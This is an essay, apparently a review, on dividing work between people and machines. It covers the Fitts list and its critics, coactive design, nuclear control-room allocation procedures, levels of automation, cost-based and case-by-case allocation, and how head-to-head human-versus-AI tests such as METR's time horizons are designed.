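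Their model describes a machine with a fixed menu better than it describes a language model, which accepts almost any sentence as input. Users of a language model are rarely told that their input was not understood. They are more likely to get a fluent answer to a question they did not ask, and they have to notice the mismatch themselves.

Hollnagel and Dekker are less reliable on the history. They trace the view of people as faulty machine parts to Fitts, and quote the 1951 report's complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The page they cite is in the foreword, which Viteles wrote, and the warning against the machine model comes one page later. Their description may still fit a good deal of later practice.

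Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, restate the case against substitution and apply it to generative AI. They add that designers often divide a job into pieces of arbitrary size. For example, answering a customer's complaint could count as one function or as four: reading the letter, finding the order, deciding on a refund and writing the reply. A manager might give the whole job to a person but three of the four pieces to a machine, so the result of the comparison depends on a division that nobody has justified.

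Shukla and colleagues also read more than 120 articles by designers of websites and apps, and 62 Reddit discussions with 1,575 comments. Most of these designers expected AI to take over repetitive tasks and leave them the strategic and creative ones, much as a reader of the 1951 list would. Some disagreed, and one complained that verifying the output cancelled the time saved. These remarks show that AI also creates the kind of new work Dekker and Woods had in mind, although people who post about AI are not a representative sample and their remarks do not measure how much time checking takes.

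The substitution argument has had two main replies. Lintern, in *Work-focused analysis and design*, granted that the critics had raised real issues but thought their remedies could cripple the discipline if widely adopted. De Winter and Dodou report that he also thought researchers who give up function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. They add that theories about cooperation between people and machines do not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. Such theories are also hard to test, because nobody can check how well they fit data or say what would prove them false.

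Lintern's point about engineers is about usefulness, so it doesn't address the claim that automation changes the work around it. But it counts against the advice to stop asking who does what. A hospital that buys a monitor has decided that the monitor will display blood pressure, whether or not anyone called this function allocation. The substitution argument is a good reason for designers to repeat the comparison once the machine is in use, and to include the new functions the machine has created.

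The complaint about testing is fair when applied to the question "How do we make them get along together?", which no observation could contradict, but the particular claims behind the question can be tested. A researcher can time how long people spend checking a machine's output, or test whether they have lost a skill. The list's entry on judgment has the same weakness as the question.

De Winter and Dodou also deny that Fitts's group believed in simple substitution, arguing that uniquely human abilities were a central theme of the group's list. This shows only that the group thought machines could not replace people at some functions. The question is whether they expected the remaining work to change when machines took over the others, and the warning about pilots losing their skills, elsewhere in the same chapter, is better evidence that they did.

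### Interdependence

Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) tried to turn "getting along together" into something engineers could use. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) wanted robots to work less like tools and more like teammates. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) set out a fuller method based on interdependence, meaning the relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage their need for each other.

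Some of these needs are hard, meaning the job cannot go ahead without help. A robot that can lift at most fifty pounds needs a partner for anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning each party could manage alone but the work goes better with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft needs. A two-column list leaves out soft needs because it assigns each ability to one side.

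Help also creates new needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog must then be able to tell it where to go. Johnson and colleagues regard this as the substitution myth restated for designers, who have to work out what new needs each choice creates.

Their main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into small steps and notes what each requires, including what someone must sense, decide and do. He then chooses a possible performer for each step and colours a cell to show how well that performer could do it alone:

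- Green means that the performer can do it.
- Yellow means that the performer can do it but not with full reliability.
- Orange means that the performer has some of the ability but not enough.
- Red means that the performer cannot do it at all.

The designer colours the neighbouring cells to show how each partner could help. In these cells, red means the partner cannot help, orange means the performer cannot do without the help, yellow means help would improve reliability, and green means it would save effort or time. The designer then swaps the roles and colours the table again.

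Johnson and colleagues illustrate the next stage with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through one. A person could judge this better, but only if the person could see the obstacle, the robot asked before going on, and the answer changed what the robot did. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. Fong met them with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question, and if nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. From a Fitts list, he would have learned only that people perceive patterns better.

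The group used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team controlled an identical simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, connect it to a tap and turn a valve. Four steps of picking up the hose show the kinds of answer the analysis produced.

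| Step | Robot | Remote operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the hose | Could not | Found it easy | Let the operator place a virtual hose in a 3D model that the robot used |
| Taking the footsteps | Could, if the software was good | Could add little, because of the delay | Put great effort into reliable walking software |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Supported both, so either could try |
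| Checking the grip | Could not | Could, with a suitable view | Gave the operator a movable view from outside the robot |

Positioning the hand is the step that a two-column list handles worst, because its user would pick the more reliable side and discard the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot succeeded eight times in ten and the operator nine times in ten. The user would choose the operator and accept ten failures in a hundred. If the robot could try whenever the operator failed, and their failures were unrelated, only two in a hundred would remain (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). This gain depends on the step of checking the grip, since somebody must notice the failure, and on nothing breaking in the meantime.

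The team first recorded the movements of one successful grasp and had the robot replay them from start to finish. After many failures, they saw that this had removed the operator's chance to check the grip, which the robot could not check itself. They then let the operator step through the recording and preview each movement, but a bad movement still meant stopping and recording again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement.

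In the five hose runs of the competition, the operator used 50 recordings, and half of them ran without intervention. In each run, the operator paused the robot about nine times and corrected it about seven times. Eight recordings failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The team also kept an awkward old control that moved the arm joint by joint. The operator used it for only one arm command in a hundred, but three of the five runs would have failed without it.

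IHMC won the challenge with 52 points, and the runner-up among the 26 teams scored 39. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method. No equally skilled team tackled the same problem without the analysis for comparison. The people who judged the method had also invented it, and they had put great effort into their walking software as well. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have thought of the same controls without the method.

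The method still compares people with machines, because a designer who colours a cell green for the operator and red for the robot is comparing the two for one step under stated conditions. Johnson and colleagues even made the kind of prediction that makes Fitts lists go out of date. They decided against writing software to recognise the hose because it "would never be as reliable as the human". With today's image recognition, a team might well colour that cell differently. The table would still be useful, because the designer can recolour one cell and then check which neighbouring steps relied on the old rating.

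Bradshaw and colleagues criticised the idea of simple substitution and doubted Fitts lists, but they made a broader forecast of this kind. They expected a basic asymmetry to last "for the foreseeable future", with machines limited in the generality, if not always the depth, of their reasoning, adaptation, social skill and senses, and people rich in strategies for reasoning and sensitive to context. This was a Fitts list in prose, and it has gone out of date in the same way, most of all on the generality of reasoning, since one language model can now hold a conversation, write a program and plan a design.

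### The list as a scientific theory

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory, not as a design method, so they judged it by six criteria that researchers had developed for models in cognitive science. In 2011 they found that it met all six.

De Winter and Dodou argue that the Fitts list is **plausible** because designers automate a function when a machine surpasses people at it, and otherwise see no sense in doing so. They admit that the list omits a great deal, including job satisfaction, fatigue, safety, differences between individuals, and tasks that both sides do equally well or that neither does well. They reply that no theory should include everything, and that the list's more detailed rivals have a narrow scope. One rival calculated a driver's mental workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, to space out messages from the car's equipment. De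 Winter and Dodou doubt that its figures would hold outside the laboratory. This is a reasonable defence of a simple model, but they are inconsistent about money. They count economic utility among the omissions, then name cost as one of the kinds of performance that drive automation, although none of the list's eleven statements mentions cost. Employers sometimes install a machine that does a job worse but more cheaply, such as an automated telephone line, and cheap generative AI gives them more opportunities to do so.

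**Explanatory adequacy** means that an explanation is reasonable and consistent with what is known. De Winter and Dodou point out that the eleven statements do not contradict one another and rest on what psychologists knew about human limits. Progress in AI has not changed those limits, so they still explain the machine column. The only explanation for most of the human column was that nobody had built a machine with the ability, and that explanation fails once somebody does.

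Advances in AI don't make the list any less simple. De Winter and Dodou quote the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who wrote in 2004 that no other model had replaced it for simplicity and ease of understanding. But De Winter and Dodou overstate its interpretability, because modern readers misunderstand "highly complex operations" and nobody agrees on what "judgment" covers.

They found only two shorter versions. Sheridan's gives the big picture to people and the details to the computer. In Jordan's, people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility. Jordan's version no longer fits the machines, because a machine can now be both flexible and inconsistent. Shukla and colleagues report that professionals find the results of generative AI hard to predict, yet the same kind of system can converse, write, draw and mock up an interface.

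De Winter and Dodou assess the list's **descriptive adequacy** by comparing it with existing automation. As the list would suggest, computers usually collect data and run automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide. This agreement is partly circular. Fitts and his colleagues remarked that machines excelled at the kinds of things "we have already turned over to them", so the machine column came in part from what engineers had already automated, and official handbooks later taught the list to designers. The fit has also become looser. In an example collected by Shukla and colleagues, a designer kept the judgment but left the improvising to a chatbot, which proposed three different paths for a user through a product and then worked out the one the designer chose in detail, including what happens after errors.

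The criterion of **generalisability** concerns how well a theory predicts unseen data. De Winter and Dodou point out that the Fitts list covers both physical and mental functions. They call its generalisability over time "more arguably" a strength, though they knew the evidence against it. By 2011, computers were about a billion times faster than in 1951 and could, under certain circumstances, beat people at chess, face recognition, lip-reading and general-knowledge questions.

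Their defence was that the promises of the 1960s about strong AI, a machine with general intelligence like a person's, had not come true, and that people in highly automated systems still kept track of the bigger picture. The first argument was reasonable in 2011, but it relied on machines being narrow, and it is much weaker now that a single model can work across so many subjects. The second is still true of many control rooms and cockpits. But people may keep a job because the law requires it, or because somebody has to answer for mistakes, so their presence does not prove they are better at each function. The same caution applies to a prediction that de Winter and Dodou praise. Fitts's group correctly expected people to have intensive duties in air traffic for "a good many years to come", but it did not say why they would stay.

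The defence also combines a general rule with eleven statements, and time affects them differently. The rule that designers automate what machines do better could hold in any century, but it predicts nothing specific without the statements. The statements do make predictions, but only those in the machine column have generalised well. De Winter and Dodou treat the failure of some of the others as a minor loss. Yet these failures almost all concern functions that people still perform, which are the ones designers have yet to decide about.

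## Formal methods: from a comparison to a division of work

Knowing who is better at a function does not settle who should perform it. In 1991 the engineer William Rouse distinguished three policies for allocating functions, which Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*. Under comparison allocation, designers give each function to the more capable side, as in the literal reading of the Fitts list. Under leftover allocation, they automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. Under economic allocation, they leave a function with a person if automating it would cost more than hiring someone.

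Inagaki thought all three allocation strategies could go wrong. Leftover and economic allocation ignore what people are like, and operators may be unsure which functions they are responsible for. Comparison allocation considers the operator, but someone who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so after many hours or under time pressure. Since the 1970s engineers have developed written procedures and calculations for dividing work, and each adds something that a two-column list leaves out. One of the simplest additions is to ask whether the person or the machine can perform a function well enough.

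### Two ratings for each function

In the early 1980s BioTechnology, Inc. studied how designers of military systems had divided work between people and machines. Defense Department regulations required designers to make this division as a step in the design, but Price and Pulliam report in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* that the company could not find a single case in which designers had done it systematically for a whole system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then paid the company to write a procedure for dividing work in the control rooms of nuclear power plants, which Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) describe in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*.

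They began by rejecting the assumption that a machine must be good at whatever people do badly. People and machines both sort objects by size very well at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many competing values at once. A design team should therefore rate human and machine performance separately for each function, on scales from unsatisfactory to excellent. The team can then plot the function as a point, with the human rating on the horizontal axis and the machine rating on the vertical one. The machine is better at functions above the diagonal, the person is better at those below it, and the two are equally good at those on it.

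If the team looked only at the diagonal, it would give some functions to a side that performs them poorly, because the other side is slightly worse. Pulliam and colleagues suggest that piloting an early aircraft would have been near the bottom left corner, where neither side performs well. They therefore added a minimum acceptable level on each axis and a band around the diagonal where the ratings are close. These lines divide the space into six regions.

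| Human performance | Machine performance | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Gives the function to a person |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | Gives it to a machine |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Redesigns the function, or keeps it only as a last resort |
| Acceptable and clearly better | Acceptable | Prefers a person |
| Acceptable | Acceptable and clearly better | Prefers a machine |
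| Acceptable | Acceptable and about equal | Decides on other grounds, such as cost or workers' preferences |

Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the axes or the boundaries, because each rating combines many variables that nobody knew how to measure. The plot therefore organises the team's opinions but does not make them more accurate.

Plotting the ratings does make them easier to update. When machines get better at a function that has not itself changed, its point moves straight up because the human rating stays the same. A team that kept its plot could then reconsider only the functions whose points had crossed a boundary.

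### The steps that follow

The procedure for reaching a first allocation has nineteen steps. A small team of engineers and human-factors specialists, usually chaired by an engineering psychologist, takes each function through them. The main decisions come in this order:

1. The team asks whether automation is mandatory, because the conditions would harm people, the work is beyond human ability, or law or safety policy demands it. If engineers cannot build the automation, the team redefines the function.
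2. It asks whether a person is mandatory, because of a law, a labour agreement, the need for people to keep overall control of the plant, or the lack of feasible automation.
3. It breaks the remaining functions into the activities they require, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and controlling, and estimates how well each side could perform the critical ones.
4. It gives a whole function to one side where that side is clearly preferable, and splits others, so that a machine might do the sensing and a person the deciding.
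5. It gives operators some of the tasks that either side could do well, since the operators are present and paid anyway. It leaves out tasks that are trivial or demeaning.
6. It reviews the machine's functions and returns some to people if the operators would otherwise lose track of the plant.
7. It settles what is left by cost, consistency with earlier decisions, or the preferences of the crew and managers.

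A Fitts list has no counterpart to the steps that give work back to people. Pulliam and colleagues explain why these steps are needed with the example of a small coolant leak. An automatic device correctly keeps the coolant at its set level by drawing on the reserves, but leaves the operator without the information he needs. The operator notices nothing until an alarm sounds, then orders more flow from the reserves, not knowing that they are empty.

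The team then tests its allocation by asking whether the operators can meet the demands on them, first one function at a time and then all together, and whether the costs, training, information and job satisfaction are acceptable. It sends any function that fails back for redesign. In the first allocation, the team accepts its best guess and moves on, often within a few minutes, because each round may involve several hundred decisions, but in testing it rejects anything it is not reasonably sure about.

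Almost all of this relies on expert judgement, and Pulliam and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem. They write that there were almost no figures on human performance at mental tasks, and that no algorithm could have handled all the variables anyway. If the team cannot agree, the chairman decides, and may overrule the majority. Two competent teams could therefore divide the work of the same control room differently. But each would have to record its reasons, so a later team could see which ones no longer held.

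The procedure can also hide an old list in one of its steps. In their shorter account, written while the method was still being developed, Price and Pulliam said that human control might be mandatory for developing strategies, detecting patterns and giving meaning to events. These resemble entries in the human column of the 1951 Fitts list. In the 1983 version, a team instead has to judge each time whether automation is technically feasible.

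### Degrees and stages of automation

A designer can also share a function between a person and a computer. Engineers often describe the possible arrangements with a scale that originated in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Thomas Sheridan's shortened version, from 1992, has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without help.
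2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
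9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

A higher level does not necessarily require a more capable machine. The same program could run at level 5, where the computer does nothing if nobody responds, or at level 6, where it goes ahead. A designer choosing between them has to consider whether a wrong action or a late one would do more harm, as well as how often the program is right. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

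Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that a system can be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. They divided its work into four stages, each of which can have its own level. Inagaki gives examples from aircraft:

- **Information acquisition** means collecting data and choosing what to show. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may hold back the fire bell until it reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet.
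- **Information analysis** means working out what the data imply. A navigation display can draw an arc where the aircraft should begin its descent.
- **Decision and action selection** means choosing what to do. When a collision threatens, a warning system can tell the pilots to climb. Inagaki puts it at level 4, because the pilots can disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.
- **Action implementation** means carrying out the choice. The warning system cannot move the controls, so the pilots have to fly the climb themselves.

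The four stages split one vague comparison into several narrower ones. It is hard to say whether people are better than machines at avoiding collisions, but a designer can ask separately which detects an approaching aircraft sooner and which chooses the better manoeuvre.

The levels and stages alone do not show which level to choose. As Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019) explain in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers try out levels at each stage and study the consequences for the people involved, including workload, awareness of the situation, loss of skill, and complacency (relying on the automation without checking it enough). Designers use the results to set an upper and a lower limit, then consider factors such as reliability, cost and safety. This partly answers the substitution critics' objection, since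 Parasuraman and colleagues started from the view that automation changes what people do. Their method depends on experiments that compare levels, and designers have to run their own where none exist.

Mackeprang and colleagues studied how to divide work between people and software when extracting information from people's written ideas. They wanted accurate results with little human effort, and these aims conflicted. They described the task as a series of steps without saying whether a person or the software would do each one, then defined and tested several ways to divide the steps. They warn that a description with too few steps hides possible divisions, while one with too many produces more divisions than can be tested.

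Inagaki questioned keeping the level of automation low at the last stage. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia after its pilots responded to a ground-proximity warning but left the speed brakes extended from their earlier descent. He argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes when the pilots applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, and he could hardly imagine why a pilot would want maximum thrust and speed brakes at once. This argument relies on hindsight about one accident, but it shows that the choice of level can depend on a very specific combination of circumstances.

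### What a mistake costs

Where a team has error rates, it can replace some of its judgement with arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer needs someone to check claims. A person gets 4 per cent of them wrong and costs 6 per claim. A machine gets 7 per cent wrong and costs 1 per claim. Each mistake costs the insurer 500. The expected cost of a claim is the cost of checking it plus the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error:

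- Person: 6 + (0.04 × 500) = 26
- Machine: 1 + (0.07 × 500) = 36

The person keeps the task. To find where the decision reverses, the insurer sets the machine's cost equal to the person's. If e is the machine's error rate, then 1 + 500e = 26, so e is 0.05. The machine should take over once its error rate falls below 5 per cent, even if it still makes more mistakes than the person. The decision also depends on the cost of a mistake. With the original error rates, the machine would be cheaper if a mistake cost less than about 167.

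The insurer can compare each new machine with the same 5 per cent figure as long as wages, prices and the cost of a mistake stay the same.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed a criterion of this kind for detecting faults. They separated two kinds of error, a miss and a false alarm, because these usually have different costs. They also included how often faults occur. Leaving out running costs and the benefits of correct decisions, the expected cost per inspection is:

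(fault rate × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (no-fault rate × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person misses 10 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound items, while a machine misses 2 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound items. A miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 50. If one item in a hundred is faulty, errors cost about 1.50 per item with the person and 2.68 with the machine. If one in twenty is faulty, they cost about 5.48 with the person and 3.38 with the machine. The cheaper choice changes from the person to the machine, although their error rates stay the same. A list that recorded only that machines are better at catching faults would be correct in both cases but give the wrong advice in the first.

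Sheridan and Parasuraman treat a mistake as equally harmful whether a person or a machine makes it. That is often untrue, since a program can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases before anybody notices. An average can also hide a rare disaster, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. The operator of a nuclear plant might reasonably prefer the arrangement with the least harmful worst case, even if it does worse on average.

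### When the better performer should do something else

The calculations so far treat each function separately, as if giving one to a machine had no effect on what else the machine could do. Suppose an air-traffic centre has to check flight plans and issue clearances, which are permissions for aircraft to proceed. In an hour, a machine can do 100 checks or 20 clearances, and a person can do 10 checks or 5 clearances (these numbers are also invented). The machine is better at both jobs, so a designer using a Fitts list would give it both.

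The centre needs 5 clearances an hour and as many checks as possible. It could arrange the work in three ways.

| Arrangement | Clearances | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does both jobs and the person does nothing | 5 | 75 |
| The machine does both jobs and the person also does checks | 5 | 85 |
| The person issues the clearances and the machine does checks | 5 | 100 |

The machine can issue 5 clearances or do 25 checks in a quarter of an hour, so each clearance it issues means 5 fewer checks. Each clearance the person issues means only 2 fewer checks, so the centre loses least by giving clearances to the person. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in clearances, which depends on what each side gives up rather than on who is better.

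The argument fails if machine time is plentiful. If the centre can run a second copy of the program for a quarter of an hour, the machines can issue the clearances and still do 100 checks. Software is often cheap to copy, so this matters more for software than for a crane or a scanner. The argument also fails if dividing the work loses more than the 25 checks it gains, for example because the person and the machine need time to keep each other informed. The centre still has to pay the person, which makes sense only if the extra checks are worth more than the wage.

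The division can also reverse when the machine improves. If the machine could issue more than 50 clearances an hour and everything else stayed the same, it would give up fewer than 2 checks for each clearance. It should then issue the clearances while the person does checks. If it could issue 100 clearances an hour, this arrangement would yield 105 checks instead of 100. The person would have to switch tasks even though the machine had always been better at both.

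### Static and dynamic allocation

All the methods above can produce a static allocation, which designers fix in advance and which stays the same while the system runs. Inagaki shows the drawback with two functions on an airliner, steering and controlling height. Pilots usually handle both during take-off. In the climb they may steer while automation controls the height, and in the cruise they often hand over both. They may take one or both back for the descent. A static allocation would have to automate neither function, only steering, only height control, or both for the whole flight, and none of these four designs would be practical.

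Under dynamic allocation, control of a function can pass between the person and the machine during operation. Rouse and his colleagues arrived at this idea in a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which began in the 1970s. They noticed that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting actions. They also realised that in many situations either could do a task acceptably, so there was no need to assign it permanently to one.

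Inagaki reserves the term adaptive allocation for systems that have criteria for when to switch control between human and machine, such as the operator's workload or falling performance. He gives the example of pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when the controller sends them to another runway because the wind has changed. That runway lacks the equipment for automatic landing, so they have to fly the approach by hand, under time pressure and over mountains. Control passes to the pilots only because the machine cannot continue, whereas an adaptive system would also have to take into account whether they had attention to spare.

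Either the person or the computer must also have the authority to switch control between them. If the computer decides, it may take control from a person who wants to keep it, which conflicts with the principle that people should have final authority over automation. A person who makes the decision may be too busy or tired to notice that they need help. Inagaki thought discussion alone could not settle the question, and called for mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

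### Allocation case by case

A system can also assign each case to either a person or a machine. In one method, which machine-learning researchers call learning to defer, a model handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. Developers need past cases with known correct answers, along with the model's answer and a person's answer to each. They use these to estimate how likely each side is to be wrong on a given kind of case. Some versions train the model at the same time, so that it learns mainly from the cases it will keep.

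The decision rule is the expected-cost comparison applied to one case. In the insurance example, the model has to look at every claim before anyone can decide whether to pass it on, so its cost of 1 is already spent. Passing on a claim costs another 6 for the person's time. The model should therefore pass it on if:

(model's chance of error × 500) > 6 + (person's chance of error × 500)

If the person's chance of error is 4 per cent, the right-hand side is 26, and the model should hand the person any claim that it has more than a 5.2 per cent chance of getting wrong.

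Suppose that the machine's 7 per cent error rate is an average over two kinds of claim. It gets 1 per cent of the easy claims wrong, which are four-fifths of the total, and 31 per cent of the hard ones. The person gets 4 per cent of each kind wrong. If the machine keeps the easy claims and passes the hard ones to the person, the average cost per claim is 1 for the machine's work, 4 for its mistakes and 5.20 for the person's work and mistakes. The total is 10.20, compared with 26 for the person alone and 36 for the machine alone.

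Most of this gain comes from knowing which claims are hard. If the machine passed on a random fifth of the claims instead, the average cost would be 34.20, hardly better than the machine alone. The gain also shrinks if the claims that are hard for the machine are hard for people too. The person's 4 per cent error rate came from a mixture of claims, and somebody who sees only the difficult ones all day may perform differently.

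Developers need to refit the rule whenever the model changes. Suppose a new model gets only 3 per cent of the hard claims wrong and is otherwise the same. Under the old rule, the insurer would go on paying people to check those claims, at an average of 10.20 per claim, although the new model could handle every claim for 8. A new model can also be better on average but worse at one kind of claim, and the old rule would let those mistakes through. Its confidence scores may also mean something different. Among claims scored as 90 per cent certain, the old model may have been wrong one time in ten and the new one may be wrong one time in five.

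Refitting requires testing the new model on claims with known answers. Records of people's answers remain useful for longer, but they become incomplete once the system is running, because people no longer see the claims that the machine handles. To find out whether people would now do better on those claims, the insurer has to send them a random sample.

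## Head-to-head tests: how they work and how soon they expire

An insurer that wants to divide claims between its staff and a machine needs to know how often each gets a claim wrong. Testers find out by giving people and machines the same tasks and scoring both by the same rule. This requires a more exact question than a Fitts list supplies. To test whether people surpass machines at recognising patterns, testers have to choose which people to test, what to pay them, and how much time and which tools to give them. They must also decide whether the machine has to beat the average person or the best one, and how often it has to succeed.

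### Choosing the people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to test for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Testers would give an AI system tasks covering ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A demographically representative sample of adults who had finished upper secondary school would do the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperformed.

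A score of this kind shows how much it matters whether a system is compared with the average person or the best one. Suppose a system outperforms 60 per cent of the sample on memory. It beats the average person, but two people in five still do better, so a writer could cite the same result to put memory in either column of a Fitts list. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their top standard rather than the best person in the sample, because it is difficult to put a margin of error on a maximum.

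Their ten scores would amount to a Fitts list with a measurement for each entry. So far this is a plan, and they acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They also warn that good scores on the ten faculties cannot replace testing a system on the job it will do.

A hospital that wants to know whether software reads scans as well as its radiologists needs to compare it with radiologists, not with a representative sample of people. Under several guidelines, testers may therefore choose which people to test but should report their choice. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, awards 15 points to a benchmark whose makers state human performance and explain how they measured it, including whether the people were average or expert. It awards 10 points if they give only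 the figure and 5 if they mention human performance without measuring it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important difference between the human test and the machine's.

Testers often leave out how many people they tested and how they recruited them. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined widely repeated claims that machines had surpassed people at understanding language, and found that some of the human scores were reported without either detail. One study that claimed a machine had beaten people at classifying images took its human score from a single person.

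Cowley and colleagues recommend practices that psychologists already follow. Testers should try the task on a small group first, pay a fair wage, include easy questions that reveal who is not paying attention, and report how much people differ. They should not test members of their own team, who have fixed ideas about how to do the task. Pay needs particular care on crowd-work websites because they pay by the task, so a low rate encourages hurrying. Cowley's group timed pilot participants and set a rate worth about 15 dollars an hour.

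A weak comparison group can make an ordinary machine look impressive. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, describes a 2023 study that took 195 questions and physicians' replies from a medical forum on Reddit and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22 per cent of the physicians'. The physicians were answering strangers on a website, so the result is relevant to anyone who might otherwise ask Reddit but is weak evidence of what a doctor would tell a patient during an appointment.

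### Conditions that change the winner

Cowley and colleagues also compared people with an algorithm at learning to recognise a new kind of object from very few examples. They used computer-generated objects that nobody could have seen before, and labelled each kind with a letter so that names gave no hints. Participants studied five examples of each of five kinds of object, then a single example of a sixth kind. They then sorted new objects into the six kinds, with blurred pictures as reminders of the examples. The analysis included 134 people. The algorithm stored a numerical description of each example and gave a new object the label of the stored examples nearest to it.

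| Difficulty | Examples of the correct kind | People correct | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Five | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy | One | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard | Five | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard | One | 70.4% | 36.7% |

On the hard trials, the algorithm beat people when it had seen five examples of a kind and lost badly when it had seen one. The same experiment could therefore favor the algorithm for a warehouse with a fixed stock and people for one that takes in new products every day. Cowley and colleagues attribute the losses to the algorithm's poor handling of unequal numbers of examples, since kinds with five stored examples easily outvote a kind with one. The algorithm was a simple baseline even in 2022, so its scores are no guide to current systems, but the human scores should stay useful much longer.

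Some differences between people and machines come from how they were tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used a distinction from linguistics to separate these from deeper differences. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it uses that knowledge. Someone who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

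Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fair. Testers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. He describes a case in which the third removed a reported difference. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had shown people and image-recognition networks small pieces cropped from photographs. People recognised the pieces almost perfectly down to a critical size and hardly at all below it, while the networks' accuracy fell gradually. Ullman's group concluded that human vision relies on distinct features in a way that machine vision does not. But they had selected the pieces by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing a network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply.

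In another case, networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns of bars as a "crossword puzzle", which nobody would do unprompted. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the same list, the participants agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

Some differences also remain when the test is fair. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and none did much better than chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers and the shapes were very simple, so Firestone thought the difference was real, at least for that type of network. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to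 language models.

On the day a machine is installed, only its performance matters, because the operator has to work with it as it is. But knowing what causes a performance gap helps a designer judge how long a human advantage is likely to last. A gap caused by a restricted list of labels or poor instructions can close as soon as somebody changes them, without any advance in AI, whereas a gap in competence usually takes a new or retrained machine to close.

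### Measuring by length of task

Most tests produce a percentage score, which is hard to relate to a day's work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports a length of time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the system itself works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

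METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

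METR fits a curve to these results. In the version that METR (2026) set out in a March post on its modelling choices, the chance that a system succeeds at a task of length t is:

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

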